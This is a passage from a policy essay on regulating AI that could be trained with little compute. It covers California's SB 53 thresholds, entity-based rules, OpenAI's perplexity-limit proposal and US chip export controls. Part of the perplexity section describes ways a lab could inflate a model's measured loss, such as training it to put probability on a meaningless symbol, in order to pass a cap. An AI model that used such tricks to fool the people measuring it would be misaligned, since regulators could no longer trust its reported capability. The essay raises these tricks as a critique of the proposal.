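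The statement, as IT之家 reports it, doesn't name the models or give a total for any of them, so a reader can't tell whether a typical one used 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 10^25. It also doesn't explain what Anthropic counted. The European Commission expects providers to include the compute they spend on generating training data, while SB 53's definition doesn't mention it, so the same model could be below 10^26 by California's definition and above it by Europe's.

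The statement also gives no total for research, which a small team would have to pay for unless it could copy a published method.

This gives the small-compute scenario limited support. It shows that 10^26 FLOP is no longer a reliable minimum for a leading model, which weakens the assumption that advanced AI needs very large compute. But training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still take about 4,000 H100-years and cost around $70 million in computing. That is 50 times the total for the 10^24 FLOP learner and far more than a small team could afford.

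### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal and Sacks's objection

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish thinks this change would affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for federal legislation on AI safety. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use, so the rules would cover developers of much less capable systems. He argued that the proposal could help established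 companies against smaller rivals, because big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups can.

Sacks is right about fixed costs. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^25 FLOP, which costs around $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A start-up could raise that much, and might then need lawyers and outside evaluators before it had any customers.

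His comparison with leading models looks weaker after McCandlish's disclosure four days later. If some models that advanced the state of the art used less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not a hundred times. His objection also depends on which developers the law would cover. IT之家 describes Anthropic's recommendation as applying to large developers. A federal law with a revenue test like California's would exempt most of the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect, but one that used compute alone would not.

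California added its revenue test for the same reason. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in an earlier analysis that a $100 million minimum would avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised the minimum to $500 million.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another response to the weakness of compute thresholds is to regulate the companies themselves. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in their 2025 paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The rules would apply to a company based on characteristics such as how much it spends on AI research and development. They could cover how the company manages risk across all its work, however much compute a particular model used.

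This would fix several problems with SB 53. Anthropic would have the same duties for a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP as for one trained with 2 × 10^26. OpenAI could not avoid a duty by pointing out that an unreleased model had not reached the threshold. A large company with a continual learner would not have to decide when training ended, and it would gain nothing by using distillation to keep a model's official compute total low. Companies would also know in advance whether the rules applied to them, because they know their budgets before they know how a training run will turn out.

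The proposal would not have corrected the definition of harm, which legislators would have to change separately. A law could cover every model OpenAI owns and still require reports only after someone was hurt.

SB 53 is already partly entity-based, since its revenue test applies to the company. But that test adds duties only once one of the company's models exceeds the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would remove the compute threshold, so a rich company could no longer avoid regulation by training efficiently.

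A proposed California ballot measure would combine the two approaches differently. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, it would create a state commission to regulate companies with substantial AI research in California. The commission would regulate a company only if it met a test of scale, based on factors such as its valuation, capital raised or spending, and also controlled a system above a capability level set by the commission. A valuation test could reach a company working on a new kind of learner, such as David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product yet, years before a revenue test would.

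### A ten-person company with a general learner

Suppose ten people in California copy a published method and train a general learner with 10^24 FLOP. They rent 80 H100s for a year, which costs about $1.4 million. Salaries and other expenses bring their annual spending to perhaps $5 million. They have no revenue, and so far only they use the learner.

| Rule | Who it covers | The ten-person company | Covered? |
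|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | 1 percent of the threshold | No |
| SB 53, full duties | The same developers, if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 percent of the threshold and no revenue | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Large developers, for models above 10^25 FLOP | 10 percent of the threshold and not large | No |
| A 10^25 threshold with no size test | Any developer above it | 10 percent of the threshold | No |
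| Entity-based regulation | Companies with very large AI budgets | About $5 million a year | No |
| Proposed ballot measure | Companies above set levels of scale and capability | Probably capable enough, but small unless investors value it highly | Probably not |

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would still miss the learner, which needs only a tenth of that compute. Entity-based regulation also fails because it targets large companies. Anthropic's recommendation combines the two approaches, which narrows the rule further because a developer has to meet both conditions. These proposals would make it harder for large companies to escape the rules with efficient models, but they would not cover a small company with a powerful model.

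The company might come under SB 53 later if it sold the learner. If 10,000 copies ran at 10^15 FLOP per second and pooled what they learned, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little under four months. With 1,000 copies, it would take about three years. But the law counts modifications that "the developer applies". The company could argue that learning on customers' machines doesn't qualify, because the customers supply the experience and run the hardware.

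The revenue test would be slower still, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the company earned $600 million in its first year of sales, the full duties could not begin until the next January. Until then, it would owe at most the basic duties, even if thousands of businesses depended on the learner.

SB 53 also might not treat the learner as a foundation model, because the law requires such a model to be "trained on a broad data set". A court might decide that years of varied experience in simulated worlds count as one, but a lawyer for the company could plausibly argue that they don't.

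Suppose one of the ten employees became worried that the learner was dangerous. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if they work for a frontier developer. California's general whistleblower law, as the committee's analysis summarises it, protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Training a learner below every threshold may not violate any law, so this employee could have less protection than someone with the same worry at OpenAI. This gap is particularly bad because the project's employees are among the few people who would know it existed.

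Legislators could fix this without changing the compute threshold by protecting anyone who reports a serious danger from an AI system, whatever the size of the employer. Ordinary researchers would have no forms to fill in. But a whistleblower with only nine colleagues would still be easy to identify, and the law can't do much about that.

### What California may change in 2027

SB 53 requires the state to review its definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the reviewers must consider. They should prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers know early whether the law will apply to them.

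A compute threshold does fairly well on these criteria for a language model trained in a large data centre, but badly for a continual learner in an office, because its total compute keeps growing and outsiders can't easily check it. A capability test would be more relevant to the danger but harder to apply before training. The department can only recommend changes, so the Legislature would have to pass them.

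Even some people who like a narrow law support changing the definition. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope but says its definition of a frontier model could be better. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make.

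Newsom's latest recommendations, published on 18 November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), could go much further. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

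If "all AI companies" includes those with ten employees and no revenue, these standards would cover the hypothetical company while it was still training its learner. In principle, that would be a big improvement on SB 53, but the state would still have to know that the company existed and decide what independent testing to demand from every small developer in California.

### What a lower threshold would cost researchers

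California could also keep a compute threshold but set it low enough to cover the ten-person company. The threshold would have to be slightly below 10^24 FLOP to cover this learner, or below 10^23 FLOP to cover one trained on eight H100s in a year.

Sacks's point about fixed costs matters much more at that level. Suppose a proper outside assessment of catastrophic risk costs $100,000. The real cost could be very different, but using one figure shows how the burden changes with the size of the training run.

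| Threshold (FLOP) | Computing cost of a run at the threshold | Extra cost of a $100,000 assessment | Would it cover the 10^24 FLOP learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 0.07 percent | No |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 0.7 percent | No |
| Just below 10^24 | $1.4 million | 7 percent | Yes |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | 70 percent | Yes |

An assessment costs very little compared with training a model at 10^26 FLOP, but it adds 70 percent to the computing bill at 10^23. A university group might then have to choose between paying for the assessment and paying for another researcher. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be about seven times what the group had spent on compute.

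A much lower threshold would also cover many harmless projects. A language model with 8 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes nearly 10^24 FLOP to train, although it is small enough to run on a good laptop. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover most of the smaller models that the European Commission lists in its guidelines. It would probably not cover specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, since they aren't designed for general use, but it would cover academics who study how language models learn.

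The state could instead lighten the duties. If everyone above 10^23 FLOP had to file SB 53's basic report, each group would probably spend a few hours on it. The state would get a list of developers that included the ten-person company. An official who read that the company's model was intended to do any office job might call the company.

I would expect most entries to be much less informative than that, because the basic report doesn't ask about dangerous capabilities.

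A developer also has to file the report only when it releases a model, so a team that kept its learner private would never have to file one. California could require registration before training, as some supporters of compute thresholds suggest, and honest researchers would mostly comply. But a team that wanted to stay hidden could train on 80 rented chips without registering, and the state would be no more likely to notice than it is now.

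## Limits set on ability instead of compute

A compute threshold low enough to cover a small-compute learner would also cover many harmless projects. An alternative is to limit what an AI system can do, however much compute it was trained on. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They don't say where to set it, who would check, or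 what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

They do suggest a measure, called perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it was not trained on. The model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually appear in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

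Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss in the scaling laws. This loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. A better model has a lower loss, so a limit on ability would forbid laboratories from training a model below a set loss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a good predictor, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He also published the losses of OpenAI's own models, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that did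 the mathematics. The losses were measured on OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

An advantage of limiting perplexity instead of compute is that the limit would still apply if a team used a better algorithm to reach 0.76 with a thousandth of the usual FLOP. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a member of METR who prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP supports this view.

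### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's losses and general ability scores. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the figures go back to the first Claude model of 2023 and include three models that Anthropic has not released. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

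Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. He compared losses with Anthropic's ability score, which combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
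| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress between those two models.

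Kaplan also thinks a laboratory could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

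A less obvious trick would be for a company to train its model to put 20 percent of its probability on a meaningless symbol at every step. The probability of every real token would fall by a fifth, which would add 0.22 to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 0.98, about the same as GPT-3.5. The company could discard the symbol whenever it appeared, and the model would work as well as before. An auditor who could read the training code would catch this. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating, such as when a company switches to a training goal other than predicting the next token.

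His third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) adds that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection matters for the small-compute scenario because David Silver and Richard Sutton both want AI to learn from its own experience, and a perplexity limit would give large companies another reason to work on that.

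### How much a perplexity limit would slow AI

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's ability index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. A perplexity limit would therefore at most halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading laboratories, which would also have more reason to improve everything else once pretraining was limited.

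Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, as a standard that laboratories could tighten later. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that their companies weren't allowed to use at full scale, and that someone could leak or steal those methods. For language models, this would help rivals catch up, but they would still need a large data centre. If one of the methods could produce general AI on eight chips, a leak would let thousands of groups use it, and few of them would have agreed to any limit. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a standard that also restricted research into new pretraining methods.

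### An agent that learned by acting

Kaplan's examples are all language models, whose loss is at least some guide to their ability. The loss of an agent that learned by acting may have no useful connection to its ability.

Some agents have no perplexity because they assign no probabilities to words. DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games, estimated only how valuable each joystick move would be. An engineer could attach a text output to such an agent, but without training on text it would do no better than guessing. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 100,000 and a loss of 11.5. Any limit set near the perplexity of today's best models would not restrict the agent, even if it could run a factory.

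An agent that had learned language from people would do better on OpenAI's test, but perhaps not by much. A surgeon who had never programmed would be very bad at predicting the next token of a company's source code. This shows very little about how intelligent the surgeon is or how soon they could learn to program.

Testers could reasonably measure how well an agent predicts the results of its actions, instead of how well it predicts text, because planning requires such predictions. The WARC network, which learned the rules of unfamiliar games by predicting the next frame, would suit a test like that. But the result would depend heavily on the agent's surroundings. An agent working in a quiet warehouse could predict almost everything it sees, while one that trades shares could not, even though the trading agent might be more capable. Testers could put every agent in the same simulated world,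 but they would then be measuring how well each agent knew that world.

Timing the measurement is also harder. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. A continual learner has no such break in its training, so somebody would have to choose when to measure its loss and how often.

Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add three: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would suit an agent better than perplexity because they concern what it does, but most existing benchmarks can only test systems that read and write. The effect on AI research is hard to judge from outside, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring it takes direct evidence from within AI companies. A ten-person company that had just built its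 first learner would also have no earlier pace of research to compare with.

### Present skill and learning speed

All these tests measure what a system can do at the time of the test. For a language model with frozen parameters, the result stays useful for a while, although OpenAI raised one model's ARC-AGI-3 score just by changing two settings. For a system that keeps learning, the result could be out of date within days.

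Suppose a law forbids any system from scoring above 50 on a test of skills useful for making weapons, and developers must run the test every 90 days. A frozen model scores 45 and stays there. A continual learner scores 20, so it passes by a wider margin, but it gains a point a day. It reaches the limit after 30 days and could then spend 60 days above it before the next test.

Tests of dangerous tasks measure particular skills that developers have specified in advance. In a test for biological weapons described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. A large difference is strong evidence that the model is dangerous now, while a small one is reassuring about that version of the model and that kind of attack. If the model keeps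 learning, that reassurance doesn't last, and later tests may reveal the danger only once the model has the skill.

To test how quickly a system learns, testers could invent a programming language or a harmless laboratory procedure, which the system could not have met before, and record how its performance improved with practice. Such a test could give a warning before the system had seen any dangerous material. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning speed to a limited extent, but its games are short and simple.

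METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", which measures how an AI agent's results on a research problem improve as it spends more on computing, and compares this with what the same money would achieve spent on human labour. It uses continuous scores instead of a pass mark, so it needs fewer trials to tell models apart. A learning-speed test could use the same sort of curve, with hours of practice in place of money.

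Quick learning is also what makes a general learner useful, so a strict limit on learning speed would be close to a ban on general learners. A system that can master accounting in a week would do badly on any test that treated fast learning as a danger, whether its owner wanted it for accounting or for designing weapons. Learning speed may also vary between subjects, so a system that masters an invented programming language in a day might still struggle with chemistry.

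Learning-speed tests would be better used to decide how often to repeat the dangerous-task tests. If a learner needs 400 hours of practice to master a harmless skill about as difficult as the dangerous task, testers should test the learner for the dangerous task at least once every 400 hours of its experience. For a learner in the physical world, that is about every 17 days. In a simulation running 80 times faster than real time, a speed Steven Byrnes estimated from AlphaStar, it is every five hours. Nobody could organise a trial with human novices that often, so most checks would have to be automatic and less thorough.

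Testing can also change a continual learner. If testers spend a week asking it to plan simulated attacks, it may be better at planning them by the end. They would need to test a copy, prevent it from sharing what it learns with other copies, and delete it afterwards.

### Finding the system to test

OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their scores because they had the models and chose to test them. Even with the best test of ability, a regulator can't assess a system until someone submits it or the regulator finds out that it exists.

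Compute thresholds were meant to solve this problem. A company planning a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs thousands of chips, and a regulator can ask about the run while the company is still installing them. A planned system's ability has no such visible sign. A regulator could ask a language-model developer to forecast the model's loss before a large run, but the inventors of a new kind of learner might have nothing to base a forecast on.

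Replacing compute thresholds with tests of ability could therefore make a small developer harder to find. The ten-person company with a learner trained on 10^24 FLOP would not be part of an agreement between leading laboratories. If it wanted to sell the learner to hospitals or banks, they could demand independent test results first, and the company would have a good reason to cooperate. If it put the learner online for download, researchers might test it within hours, but other people would already have copies. If it kept the learner to itself, the learner might never be tested.

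*Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2023, pointed out that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year while the number of people trying to build it grows. It said that stopping its development would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman's 2026 proposal asks only that laboratories agree on limits. That could work while only a few rich companies can reach those limits. If small teams could reach them too, someone would first have to find those teams, and neither perplexity nor any of Kaplan's additional measurements would help with that.

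## United States export controls on AI chips

Export controls limit the chips that AI developers can buy, so they can work without anyone finding or testing an AI system. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the controls and aims them mainly at China. The controls could not stop China from training a general learner that needed only 10^24 FLOP, the central brain-based estimate, because 80 H100 chips could perform that much computation in a year. They would still limit how many copies of the learner China could run and how many experiments its laboratories could try.

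### How the rules classify a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip is working with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 4,992. The H100 scores about 15,800.

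The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it because buyers could otherwise have combined many smaller data-centre chips to get the same computing power. The full limits appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

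| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it belongs in the stricter category even though it is less than half as fast as an A100.

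These limits are looser for consumer graphics cards. They apply to a chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres only if its TPP is at least 4,800. The RTX 4090, the gaming card that Steven Byrnes thinks could run a human-level system, has a TPP of about 5,300. The 2023 rule let sellers ship such cards to China without a full licence, except to military users, if they notified the Bureau first and it did not object within 25 days. Nvidia released a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, to stay below the limit.

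### From October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800, an H100 with slower connections, for Chinese customers. The Bureau concluded that chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and in October 2023 it replaced the connection test with one based on performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

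The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) set out a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It would also have controlled the parameters of some closed models, using a training-compute threshold that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives as 10^26 FLOP. A learner trained with a hundredth of that compute would have been exempt. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this "diffusion rule".

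The policy then loosened and tightened again within a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would deny licences to export Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. Since January 2026, the bureau has reviewed each application individually, and its conditions include capping a chip's shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that companies headquartered in China need licences wherever they operate.

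The controls still largely did not cover renting chips remotely. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing cloud computing was not an export. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) narrowed this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, and formally withdraws the diffusion rule.

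Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for remote access as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, counted across data centres that work as one. A Chinese company that rented 80 H100s abroad would use about a tenth of the limit and could train the 10^24 FLOP learner in a year. If it rented 750, it could finish in under six weeks.

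The Bureau deliberately left room for small projects. The November rule is meant to keep "significant" volumes of computing from companies that might train or run advanced models for military and intelligence work. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau similarly describes its less strict category as chips that a well-resourced developer could use to train large AI systems. Missing 80 chips would therefore not defeat the controls' stated purpose. But the Bureau limits computing because it worries that AI could help design weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a general learner trained on 80 chips might do both.

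### Eighty chips among hundreds of thousands

To deny a country this training run, the United States would have to keep that country's supply below 80 H100s, or below 20 if the country could wait four years. China already has far more than that, even by low estimates.

Some of China's AI chips arrive illegally. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $40,000 per H100, including its share of the server, $3 billion, roughly the difference between the two figures, would buy 75,000 chips.

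Other estimates are much higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A large H100 cluster needs about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so that is equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. The headline figure in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* is a little higher. Grunewald (2026) thinks, in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably provide almost half of China's AI compute. But Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

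The disagreement hardly matters for a learner that needs little compute, because even a hundredth of the 75,000 suggested by the trade records would be enough for nine training runs a year.

China also makes its own chips. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the country's AI server market at 41 percent in 2025, while Nvidia's had fallen to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, then head of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each chip did only half the work of an H100, 200,000 of them could do the training run more than a thousand times.

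Gaming cards are another source of compute. Manufacturers ship more than 30 million desktop graphics cards a year worldwide. If one in a thousand matched an RTX 4090, that would be 30,000 cards, and about 1,000 of them could do 10^24 FLOP in a year. In practice they would do less, because they have small memories and slow connections.

| Supply | Approximate equivalent in H100s | 10^24 FLOP training runs per year |
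|---|---|---|
| Gap in the Malaysian trade records | 75,000 | 940 |
| 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips | 1.2 million | 15,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025, at Kessler's upper limit | 100,000 | 1,250 |
| 30,000 high-end gaming cards | 2,500 | 31 |
| Remote access just below the new limit | 760 | 9 |

Better enforcement would not change the result much. If smugglers tried to bring in 75,000 chips, customs officers would have to stop about 99.9 percent of them to let fewer than 80 through. Eighty H100s fit in ten servers, which one lorry could carry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on checking how buyers use chips after the sale and on noticing when chips are diverted, but provide no way to do either. Even large legal sales are hard to vet. According to Mills, the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office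 appeared to be vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

### What a limit on chips would still restrict

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s and cannot get any more. It has copied a published method for building a general learner. Each instance of the learner needs 10^15 FLOP per second to work at human speed, which takes two and a half chips running at 40 percent of their peak. The table shows what the country could do if it used every chip for a single purpose, and how much this depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed.

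| FLOP per second for each copy | H100s per copy | Copies running at human speed | Or full training runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.25 | 400,000 | 12,500 |
| 10^15 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 1,250 |
| 10^17 | 250 | 400 | 12 |

On the middle estimate, the country could run 40,000 copies. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 175,000 full-time workers. That would add very little to the workforce of a country the size of China, but a great deal to its weapons laboratories or hacking teams. A limit on chips therefore does most to restrict uses that need huge numbers of copies, such as automating a large part of the economy. It does very little to restrict a project that needs 40 copies, which would take 100 chips.

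Chips used for research would be unavailable for this work. Each full-length training run uses 80 H100-years, enough to run 32 copies for a year. If the country divided its chips equally between the two, it could run 20,000 copies and try 625 new versions of the learner each year. With ten times as many chips, it could have ten times as many of both.

The limit would barely delay the first learner. At 80 times real time, the speed Byrnes estimated from AlphaStar, 200 H100s could give a learner 30 years of experience in about four and a half months. The country could train 500 learners at once at that speed, though giving each learner more chips might not make it learn faster.

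After training, the country would have to choose between running more copies and running faster ones. A copy that thought ten times faster than a person would need 25 chips, so the country could run only 4,000 such copies. If copies could pool what they learned, extra chips would also help every copy learn faster. Otherwise, extra chips would add workers without making any of them more skilled.

Better software would weaken these limits over time. One study found that the compute needed to train language models fell 2.8-fold a year. If the compute needed to run each copy fell as fast, the same 100,000 chips could support nearly 900,000 copies after three years. Rivals could use the same improvements, so the controls might preserve their lead in the number of copies even as the restricted country's own learners became much more dangerous.

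The controls might also work better by limiting memory than by limiting arithmetic. TPP measures only arithmetic, but Jacob Cannell expects a brain-like learner to need about 1,000 graphics processors because of its memory requirements. If he is right, the limits on high-bandwidth memory would matter more than the limits on TPP. But China has far more than 1,000 processors.

### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

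Some critics think the controls encourage the kind of AI they are least able to stop, because a developer with few chips has more reason to look for methods that need fewer. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised a similar public comment, which predicted that China would be under growing pressure to keep up in AI and that "all viable paths for doing so may be explored".

The usual evidence comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to its December 2024 technical report, the final training run for its V3 model used 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at rental prices. By the 6ND formula, counting only the 37 billion parameters used for each token, the main training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, which V3 matched or beat on many tests. It is also about three times the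 central brain-based estimate, so a company under export controls has already completed a larger run than the small-compute learner would need.

Some of DeepSeek's methods were clearly a response to the controls. The H800's weakness was its slow connections to other chips, so DeepSeek's engineers had more reason to reduce traffic between chips than an American company with H100s would have had. They limited each token to parts of the network on at most four machines, and they reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

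The case that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient overall is weaker. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and failed experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, far more than a small team could afford. Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, but Barnett's count of innovations supports the same conclusion, since most of those in V3 came from other people's work. Anthropic has also become more efficient, despite having far better access to chips.

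It is also unclear how scarce chips have been for Chinese developers. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. If developers trained the models on those chips, the models are poor evidence of what developers can achieve without them.

Chip scarcity probably pushes developers towards efficiency, but it also leaves them with fewer chips for experiments, and the second effect could easily be larger. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Nothing DeepSeek did for V3 resembles a general continual learner. Richard Sutton and John Carmack are both looking for more efficient ways to learn, although both can legally buy as many chips as they can afford. Dropping the US controls to avoid encouraging such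 research in China would definitely let Chinese laboratories run more copies and more experiments, and would probably delay the discovery of the method only slightly.

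## An international limit on training, and how small projects could be monitored

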